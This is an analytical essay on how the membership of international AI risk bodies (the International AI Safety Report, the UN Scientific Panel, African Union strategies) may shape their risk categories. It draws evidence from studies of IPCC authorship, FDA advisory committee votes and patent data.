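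A footnote in the 2026 edition lists four of the six: bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. It omits market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research and development, arguably the two of most interest to poorer countries. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword that the edition reviews "concentration of power", but no section has that title.

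Judging by the page numbers in the tables of contents, the six sections took up 38 of the 87 pages on individual risks in 2025. The environment section was the longest of the 13, at 11 pages. The section on loss of control shrank from ten pages in 2025 to eight in 2026, but its share of the risk pages rose from 11% to 16%.

Bengio wrote that the team had narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation", partly because the UN Panel would cover broader concerns. This was something of a gamble, because nobody could yet know which risks the Panel would choose. Diplomats were already negotiating over the Panel when the Report's planning phase ended in July 2025, but the General Assembly did not create it until the following month, and it got its members only in the month the Report came out.

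The Panel's first text covers bias, the environment and privacy, and treats concentration and the gap between countries at length, but it mentions copyright only twice, in passing. The 2025 Report has a section on research about models trained on copyrighted work, while both bodies' 2026 texts contain almost nothing on the subject.

The new focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities doesn't fully account for the list either. The list kept job losses but dropped environmental damage, although the largest models are a major reason for building new data centres. Somebody had to decide that only job losses counted as an emerging risk, and the Report doesn't explain that decision.

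Only 13 of the 33 writers in 2026 had worked on the previous edition, so the new writers may have preferred a narrower list of risks. But a change of scope can also change who takes part. Emma Strubell, known for measuring how much energy language models use, and Chinasa Okolo, who studies the AI divide, were writers in 2025 but not in 2026. A team that no longer covers environmental risks has less reason to recruit an expert on energy use. Someone who compared the two membership lists without knowing about the new scope could easily mistake the effect for the cause.

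### What the UN Panel put first

Differences in mandate alone explain at least one row of the table. The General Assembly's resolution limits the UN Panel to non-military AI, so its report could not have covered autonomous weapons, whoever its members were. The African Union had no such limit, and its strategy discusses these weapons and warns that AI systems could wrongly predict a conflict and lead both sides to escalate.

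Within its mandate, the Panel covered a lot of ground. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* has seven domains:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

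Critics think this breadth hides a clear order of priority. Tucker and colleagues object that frontier AI and catastrophic risk come first, as they do in some prominent members' research. They add that readers can't tell whether this order reflects the members' judgement of the risks or simply who the members are.

The text only partly matches their description. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sets out eight general findings before the seven domains. Two are mainly about frontier models. One is that their abilities are growing faster than anyone can measure or govern them, and the other is that AI agents need new forms of oversight. Three other findings are about the concentration and unequal distribution of AI. The executive summary has about 130 words on harms already happening, such as sexual deepfakes and chatbots that encourage delusions, then about 145 on possible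 catastrophes and 40 on inequality.

The critics have a stronger case about which technology gets attention. The Panel calls general-purpose models the main topic of its report. Task-specific systems, such as tools that screen for eye disease, appear mostly as success stories. The Panel does warn about opaque systems that make decisions about people, but none of its case studies is about welfare payments, credit or policing, where simpler algorithms have caused much of the harm.

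Readers also disagreed about what the document emphasized. The Kurdish outlet Rudaw opened its story with the lack of any scientific guarantee that AI will stay under human control. *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, a summary by the Nigerian group Media Rights Agenda, began with the warning that countries will not share the benefits equitably without investment. Both accounts are fair. The table's "stressed" marks and the critics' complaint therefore depend to some extent on the reader's judgment.

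### Members' research and the case for the Panel's order

The reference list supports the claim that the Panel's emphases mirror its members' work. The Panel cites the 2026 Report, which Bengio chaired, at least seven times, including for the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on incomplete evidence or risk acting too late.

Members evidently brought their own research to topics far from catastrophe as well, and it influenced the report in several different ways. Anna Korhonen of Finland co-wrote a study that the Panel cites several times to show that AI serves only a small fraction of the world's languages. The Panel also cites work by Tuka Alhanai, from the United Arab Emirates, on improving models in African languages. An essay co-written by Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany is the basis for a full page on why fluent text is often false. Korhonen's influence is also a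 good example of substantive representation, since most of the neglected languages are spoken far from Finland.

The case for putting catastrophic risk first is that the harm would be severe and some mistakes can't be reversed. The Panel had to be selective in a short report, and it says it chose "some of the most pressing" issues. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said at the launch that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, on its own or through malicious users. If even a modest chance of such harm outweighs a certainty of smaller harms, a panel of any nationality should rank the risks in a similar order.

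Some of the evidence is strong. The Panel describes frontier models that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in widely used video software. With the help of such models, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The Panel seems to have been more cautious where evidence was weaker. It lists biological and chemical misuse by private groups as an evidence gap and calls the extent of the risk "poorly understood". A panel that simply wanted to promote catastrophic risks would probably have given this one a section, as the Report does.

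The Panel itself points out that research on the impacts of AI comes mostly from rich, English-speaking places. Ranking risks by the strength of the evidence therefore favours risks that researchers have had the money to measure.

Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish summaries of its meetings and explain how it selects priorities, what counts as consensus and how it handles minority views. Such records could settle part of the argument. If they showed that Ugandan and Senegalese members had pushed for the passages on loss of control, for example, the theory that a few prominent members imposed those passages would look much weaker.

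They also argue that when the Panel describes existing rules as inadequate for frontier models, it draws attention away from laws already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI, and may encourage governments to improvise. Their example is an American export-control order of June 2026, which forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days.

### Harms that African authors say the agenda misses

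The African Union sorts risks mainly by what they threaten:

- **Environmental risks:** carbon emissions, water use and electronic waste.
- **System-level risks:** bias and loss of privacy.
- **Structural risks:** job losses, gender inequality, the AI divide and threats to intellectual property.
- **Risks to African values:** disinformation, foreign influence, surveillance and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

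The EU's AI Act grades AI systems by level of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. Okolo and Raji link the African Union's concern for the environment to pollution from mining in the Congo and oil spills in Nigeria, caused largely by companies from the Global North.

Neither this list nor the strategy's section on safety and security has an entry for loss of control or biological weapons. African officials and experts led the drafting, with technical support from UNESCO, but used a British government list as a starting point for some of these priorities. The safety section groups threats as digital, political or physical, and cites an annex to the discussion paper that the British government published before the Bletchley summit.

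Segun and colleagues call the 2025 Report the "gold standard" and adopt its three groups of risks (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks), but they put different risks in them. The Report's sections on malicious use cover fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical attacks. Segun and colleagues start with governments that spy on their own citizens. They describe activists' fears about facial recognition cameras in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe, and in Uganda, where police say the technology has helped them arrest more than 836 suspects.

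The paper also counts foreign influence as malicious use. It cites Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres as one example, and describes Chinese and American strategies as "something of a digital land grab". Its top-level headings match those of the 2025 Report, so a comparison of headings alone would miss that the paper raises concerns about Huawei and the Report about pathogens.

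The two African documents aren't independent of each other or of the larger bodies. Rachel Adams contributed to both, and Tegawendé Bissyandé, another of the paper's authors, sits on the UN Panel. Two more authors work for Qhala and the Equiano Institute, both of which reviewed the 2026 Report.

Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what an AI system can do, such as deceive people or help with a biological attack. Deployment risks depend on where and how people use it. Orembo, who works at the think tank Research ICT Africa, gives four examples:

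- a credit score that shuts out informal workers
- a digital identity scheme that citizens can't realistically refuse
- an automated welfare system with no right of appeal
- a medical translation tool that fails in a language nobody tested

A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause these harms. Orembo argues that most safety rules assume working courts, strong regulators and a press able to expose failures. A company's transparency report does much less good where no regulator has the staff to read it than where a regulator can act on it.

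Orembo accepts that frontier risks deserve serious attention, and the UN Panel's report lends Orembo some support. It describes machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak. The software translated smallpox as syphilis, and antibiotics as intravenous insecticides in text telling patients what they had received. The title of Orembo's essay is therefore a little too strong, at least for the Panel, though the Panel's report gives much less attention to the other three examples.

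### Worries about catastrophe outside the richest countries

Some institutions and researchers in the Global South do stress the dangers of very powerful AI. In 2021, two years before Bletchley, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on governments to keep AI under human control and to make this a human rights principle. The Commission may have been thinking more of automated decisions and weapons than of runaway AI, but the principle covers both. Segun and colleagues include existential risks in their definition of AI safety. They also cite a 2024 paper in which Cecil Abungu and others argue that countries in the Global South need to care about highly capable AI.

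In his foreword to the 2026 Report, Vaishnaw singled out thresholds for dangerous capabilities as a practical way to prevent serious failures, and tied safety in the Global South to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. China's national cybersecurity standards committee went further in its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, which lists the possibility of future AI trying to seize control from humans.

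These few examples can't show how common such views are, but they are a reason not to assume that a panel with more members from Nairobi, Delhi or Beijing would drop loss of control from its list of risks.

### What the news media reported

Risk lists also come from outside expert bodies. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines which harms news outlets report, starting with a database of online news and narrowing it in stages.

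| Stage | Articles left |
|---|---|
| English-language articles with an AI keyword, January 2022 to October 2024 | 1,218,058 |
| From national news outlets | 235,636 |
| From outlets with a suitable rating of political leaning | 163,314 |
| Text could be downloaded | 42,853 |
| Mention an impact of AI | 32,439 |
| Mention a negative impact | 16,312 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o did the last two steps. One author labelled 300 articles by hand to test whether the model could recognise an article about the impacts of AI. The model scored 0.82 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. It then summarised 47,731 negative impacts reported by outlets in 27 countries.

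Allaham and colleagues sorted the impacts into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety, cognitive risks, existential risks and environmental risks. The mix also varied with the outlets' political leaning, so two newspapers in the same country could give readers quite different ideas of what is dangerous about AI.

Ranking risks by how often they appear in news stories gives some support to people who think expert bodies overemphasise catastrophe, but none to the African Union's decision to list environmental risks first. However, the amount of coverage is a poor measure of severity because journalists mostly report events. They are more likely to cover a deepfake scandal than a future loss of control or a slowly falling water table.

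The sample is also less global than it sounds. It includes no outlets from Latin America, and because it is entirely in English, it leaves out most of the press in French-, Arabic- and Portuguese-speaking Africa. Allaham and colleagues could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted. Paywalls often blocked the rest, and newspapers that charge readers may cover AI differently from free ones. The sample ends in October 2024, well before AI gained the cyberattack capabilities that the UN Panel describes.

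### Which comparisons hold up

None of these comparisons changes the members and keeps everything else the same.

| Comparison | Other differences and links | What it can still show |
|---|---|---|
| The Report, 2025 and 2026 | New scope, a year of new evidence | Categories can change a lot while the writers' geography barely changes |
| The 2026 Report and the UN Panel | Different mandates, shared chair and sources | Little about the effect of membership |
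| The Report and the African Union | Different purposes and dates, UNESCO's support | African drafters can adopt a foreign list |
| The 2025 Report and Segun and colleagues | Different region of interest | The same headings can contain different harms |
| Expert bodies and news media | Different methods and definitions | Frequent topics in the news needn't match experts' priorities |

The first comparison is the best supported because its claim is modest. One clear case is enough to prove that risk categories can change without a matching change in where the members work. That case doesn't prove that membership is unimportant, since the chair and a few planners may have had a large say in the new scope.

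The comparison between the 2025 Report and the African paper is the most informative about the role of members' backgrounds. Both use the same three groups of risks and date from the same year, so neither the framework nor the date explains why the African paper discusses police cameras and foreign data centres. Its purpose might explain this, because anyone writing an African agenda would look for African examples. A team in Oxford with the same assignment might have produced a similar list, though it would probably have known less about places such as Bulawayo.

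The timing of the African Union's strategy partly explains why it does not discuss loss of control. The strategy came out in July 2024, when there was far less evidence about AI agents than the UN Panel had two years later. But the Bletchley Declaration, which Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed, had already named problems of control as a frontier risk in November 2023. The strategy's purpose is probably the better explanation, since loss of control is less relevant to a plan for developing Africa's AI industry.

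The chair's effect is the hardest to isolate. Loss of control appears in both editions of the Report and in the UN Panel's text, and Bengio led or co-led all three. The secretariats differ, but the Panel's text relies on the Report as a source. The agreement among the three texts could come from Bengio's influence, from shared reading or from good evidence, and the published texts don't show how much each contributed.

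The Panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The Panel's 40 members serve until 2029, so if the report's priorities change much, a change in membership is unlikely to be the reason.

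## Studies of membership and findings in climate, medicine and invention

AI panels are few and differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of their members. Researchers in other fields have had much more data, including thousands of government comments on a climate report, over 15,000 votes on drugs and 441,504 medical patents. Several of their studies link the people involved to the result, but the links are mostly moderate and other explanations are hard to rule out.

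### Who writes the climate reports

Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar (2011), in *Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why*, counted the people who wrote the IPCC's first four assessments, from 1990 to 2007. They found that 45% of countries had never had an author, all of them outside the group of industrialised countries listed in the UN climate treaty. Europeans and North Americans made up over 75% of the 4,394 authors according to the abstract, or 73% according to the paper's highlights.

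Ho-Lem and colleagues also used a regression and found that population, income per person, university education and speaking English all helped predict a country's number of authors. Participation from English-speaking developing countries was 2.5 times that from other developing countries, which suggests that the UN Panel's request for applications in English may have reduced participation from countries where English isn't spoken. African countries had more authors than the model predicted, and South American and Asian countries had fewer. Africa's share could still be small, because the model predicts few authors for poor countries with few graduates, and even a small number can exceed that prediction.

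Corbera and colleagues' *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (2016) examines where the team that assessed ways to cut emissions for the fifth assessment had trained, and finds that American and British institutions dominated. Counting members by workplace or nationality would not reveal this pattern, because someone who studied in London and now works in Nairobi counts as Kenyan by workplace and perhaps by nationality.

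The balance has improved a lot since the first assessment in 1990. Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* finds that fewer than 20% of the roughly 100 authors that year came from institutions in the Global South. For the assessment now under way, Tandon puts the share at 42% by workplace and 50% by citizenship. Of the 59 authors who work in the UK, 28 are citizens of other countries. Tandon counts all of Asia except Japan as the Global South, including Saudi Arabia, where five of the authors work at a petroleum research centre. A stricter definition would give a lower share and a smaller difference between the IPCC and the UN Panel.

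None of these counts shows whether the reports changed as their authors did.

### Whose comments the climate authors accepted

Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, connect authors to content using governments' comments on the draft summary of the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions. Research assistants compared the draft with the revised version and recorded whether the authors had acted on each comment. Because the summary cites the chapters behind each passage, Crippa and Bayer could identify the team responsible and calculate what share of it worked in the commenting country.

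They started with 4,954 comments and dropped those that were purely editorial, came from the EU, made several points or referred to several passages. This left about 3,640, which they analysed with the following model:

$$a_{icp} = \beta s_{icp} + \alpha_c + \gamma_p + \varepsilon_{icp}$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the authors acted on comment $i$ and 0 if they did not, and $s$ is the percentage of the team that worked in the commenting country $c$. The term $\alpha_c$ accounts for anything that makes a country's comments more successful in general, such as a well-staffed ministry. The term $\gamma_p$ accounts for how easy passage $p$ is to change, and $\varepsilon$ is the error term.

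For academics, $\beta$ is 0.007, so each extra percentage point of compatriots on the team goes with a 0.7-point higher chance of acceptance. The predicted chance rises from 43% with no compatriots to 63% when they make up about a third of the team. But few countries have a share that large. The United States supplied the most authors, 23 of 237, and a share of that size would raise the predicted chance by about 7 points. The average acceptance rate was 31%.

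Crippa and Bayer doubt that governments put pressure on authors, because they found no clear effect for authors employed outside universities and research institutes, a group that includes ministry staff. They think academics have career reasons to be helpful, since a report that highlights a government's priorities may bring more funding to their field. Two thirds of the 225 past authors they surveyed said IPCC reports affect national research strategies.

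A more innocent explanation is that a country with strong research on wind power will probably supply both authors for the wind chapter and a ministry that writes good comments about wind. The model controls for a country's average advantage but not for its advantage on particular subjects. Crippa and Bayer checked the length, readability and vocabulary of the comments, which are weak measures of whether a comment is right.

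Crippa and Bayer's own experiment fits the innocent explanation quite well. They showed 167 past authors six invented comments and randomly varied which government had supposedly sent each one. Respondents accepted comments from their own country about 5 points less often, a difference that could easily be chance. Detecting an effect of that size would have taken about 400 people. Crippa and Bayer suggest that respondents were more careful than in real life because each had to decide alone and could not cite the full report as justification. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

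The study defines a compatriot by country of work, and 77% of the authors were citizens of the country where they worked. If career incentives do explain the result, an emigrant would tend to favour the new country's government because it funds the emigrant's research.

Governments also try to influence the IPCC directly. Hai's *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* uses records of negotiations between states to show that governments push the IPCC's account of the science towards their own bargaining positions. Governments do not approve the AI bodies' reports line by line, so they mostly cannot influence those reports in this way.

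### Votes on drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on new drugs. Members vote individually, often on whether the FDA should approve a drug, and the votes are public. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) matched 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011 to the members' reported financial interests.

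The results are odds ratios. If a share $p_1$ of members with a certain tie vote for the company whose drug is under review (the sponsor), and a share $p_0$ of members without ties do, the odds ratio is

$$OR = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

The last column of the table shows what each ratio would mean if half of the members without ties voted for the sponsor.

| Member's financial tie | Odds ratio | p-value | Share voting for the sponsor |
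|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board, sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% |

Exclusive ties seem to matter more, perhaps because an expert who advises only one company has a clear favourite, while one who advises every company in a market may not care which of them wins. However, the difference between 1.49 and 1.16 could easily be due to chance (p is roughly 0.4, assuming the two estimates are independent). The study is decent evidence that exclusive ties go with favourable votes, but weaker evidence that ties to several companies are harmless.

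It also can't show that money changed anyone's vote, because companies may recruit advisers who already like their drug or who know the most about it. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), another study of FDA committees, points out that ties to industry may go together with expertise.

Other studies have found different results. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but the opposite using a broader one. They also found that after a law effectively excluded members with conflicts, average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed evidence on whether conflicts were linked to committee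 members' votes. The link was much stronger for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Those with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of speaking in favour of the drug, perhaps partly because people with strong views volunteer to speak.

Even the members who represent patients and consumers often have indirect ties to drug companies. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, at least one such representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group's donors included the sponsor. The study didn't test whether these representatives voted differently. For AI panels, these findings are a reason to check the funding of civil society groups as well as that of companies and academics.

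Voting procedure matters too. In 2007 FDA committees switched from voting one after another to voting simultaneously. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares the two systems using the transcripts and minutes of 563 meetings. After the switch, the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%, discussions covered more subjects, and members shared the speaking time more equally. Congress passed new rules on members' conflicts of interest in the same year, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the voting system. But if the voting system caused even part of it, two AI panels with identical members could produce different reports under different voting systems.

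### Who paid for the evidence and who drew the definitions

Panels also depend on evidence that other people produce. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined results from papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). If half of the other studies had favourable conclusions, about two thirds of the sponsored ones would.

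Standard checks of a study's methods did not explain the difference, and the sponsored studies were better at keeping participants or researchers unaware of who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often, though Lundh and colleagues rate the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Companies may also choose to test products they have good reason to expect will work, which would produce favourable results without any bias.

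AI companies supply much of the evidence that the Report and the UN Panel use. The medical findings suggest that checking each company study for obvious flaws isn't enough, because bias can come from the choice of what to test or how the results are interpreted. The medical findings don't show which way company studies of AI would be biased.

The closest medical equivalent of an AI risk category is probably the definition of a disease. *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* examines the panels that write these definitions. One panel created the category "pre-hypertension", for blood pressure slightly above normal. Bristol-Myers Squibb, Merck and Novartis, which all sold drugs for high blood pressure, each had financial ties to eight of its 11 members. This overlap may arise because companies seek out leading specialists, and specialists without ties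 might have defined the category the same way.

### Women inventors and women's health

Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) studied which topics inventors choose rather than how people judge evidence. They analysed the text of all US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010 to see whether women are more likely than men to invent for women. According to The Conversation's *Too few women get to invent*, the sample had 441,504 patents, and software from the US National Library of Medicine labelled each as focused on women, focused on men or neutral.

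Patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely than those from all-male teams to focus on women's health, so if 10% of the men's patents had that focus, 13.5% of the women's would. The figure varies with the definition of a women's team. *Female Inventors and Inventions* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2019), an earlier draft, reports 26% for teams led by women. *Fewer women receiving biomedical patents means fewer inventions to treat women* (2021) reports 18% for teams made up mostly of women. It also gives the researchers' estimate that around 6,500 inventions for women are missing because fewer women receive biomedical patents.

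Koning and colleagues found that female researchers were also more likely to discover ideas focused on women, so the difference seems to begin before anyone applies for a patent. It also extends to inventions for both sexes. According to McGill University's *Patently harmful*, women more often looked for ways to adapt existing treatments for heart attacks, diabetes and strokes to women's needs, and tested whether a drug affected men and women differently.

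The pattern held across research areas and decades, so women working in different fields can't fully explain it. The data can't show whether being a woman gave inventors the idea or whether women already interested in women's health were more likely to become inventors. This distinction may not matter much when choosing panel members, since adding people with these interests would change the topics either way. It would matter if the selectors chose women, or Africans, who had no such interests.

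### Which findings apply to AI panels

The patent study is the most relevant to the choice of risk categories. But inventors have more freedom than writers who join after a report's scope is settled, so any similar effect should be strongest among the people who plan the report. Members of the UN Panel ranked their preferred working groups, so their backgrounds may have affected who wrote about each subject more than which subjects the Panel covered.

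The climate study is the most comparable in procedure, because governments also comment on drafts of the Report. A third of the 2026 edition's writers work at British institutions, about as high a share as any in the climate data. If the same relationship held, the writers would accept British comments roughly 20 percentage points more often than if none of them worked in Britain. Nobody has tested this, and several of these writers work for think tanks, whereas the climate effect was strongest for academics.

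The findings on drug votes are harder to apply, because the size of an effect on votes is little help in estimating the size of an effect on text. An FDA committee member with a conflict has one vote among many, and a 10-point change in that member's chance of voting favourably will seldom change the outcome. Under the UN Panel's consensus rule, one member could have much more effect, or could give in without leaving a record of the objection.

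Ties to several companies appear harmless on FDA committees, but they may not be in AI. An FDA committee reviews one company's drug, so a member's ties to competitors can offset ties to the sponsor. An AI report often deals with the whole industry. A professor with grants from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI may not favour any of the three, but could still be reluctant to recommend something that would cost them all money.

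### The records needed to measure influence

The climate and drug studies were possible because the IPCC and the FDA publish a lot about their work. The IPCC's *Fifth Assessment Report (AR5) Authors and Review Editors* (2010) gives authors' names, roles and countries of residence, and newer lists add citizenship. FDA rules cover minutes, transcripts and public requests for committee records. But Crippa and Bayer could not get complete records of who had been nominated to the IPCC, and GAO, the US government's audit office, has asked the FDA to publish how it decides what counts as a conflict of interest.

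An AI body would need to publish five kinds of record for similar studies.

| Record | What researchers could do with it | Available for the AI bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Writers of each section, with employer, nationality and dates | Link people to particular passages | Mostly lists of whole teams |
| Everyone who applied or was nominated | Compare those chosen with those passed over | The UN Panel's total of over 2,600 applications |
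| Drafts, comments and the writers' replies | Measure whose requests changed the text | Two dissents by Ireland's nominee |
| Topics that people proposed during planning, and the reasons for rejecting any | See who added or removed a risk category | A general explanation in the 2026 Report |
| Each member's financial interests, by company and year | Compare members with and without ties | No individual declarations |

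The planning records are the most important records for risk categories. Crippa and Bayer's data begin with a finished draft, so their method can't detect topics removed earlier. Even a complete set of comments on the 2026 Report's drafts might not show who wanted to drop six of the previous edition's sections.

Publication needn't reveal which writer accepted which comment, since the climate study only required information about which team was responsible for each passage. It may be better not to identify individual writers. If Crippa and Bayer interpret their experiment correctly, people behave differently when others can trace a decision to them personally. Identifying writers might reduce favouritism, but it could also make them reject good comments from their own governments.

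Even with full records, small bodies produce little data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two acceptance rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about this many comments in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a difference between success rates of 43% and 63% would require about 94 comments from governments with compatriots on the relevant team and 94 from governments without. Detecting a difference between 31% and 38% would require about 720 from each group, and more if one government's comments tend to succeed or fail together. Only a few of the 29 governments with nominees for the 2026 Report also had researchers on the writing team, so a study of a single edition could probably detect only large effects.

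The Report's secretariat, which already collates the nominees' comments, could get better evidence from the same number of comments by removing the sender's name from a randomly chosen half before the writers see them. If British comments did better only with the name attached, favouritism would be the likely reason. If they did equally well without it, the British government may be sending better comments, although the writers could still tell where some of them came from.
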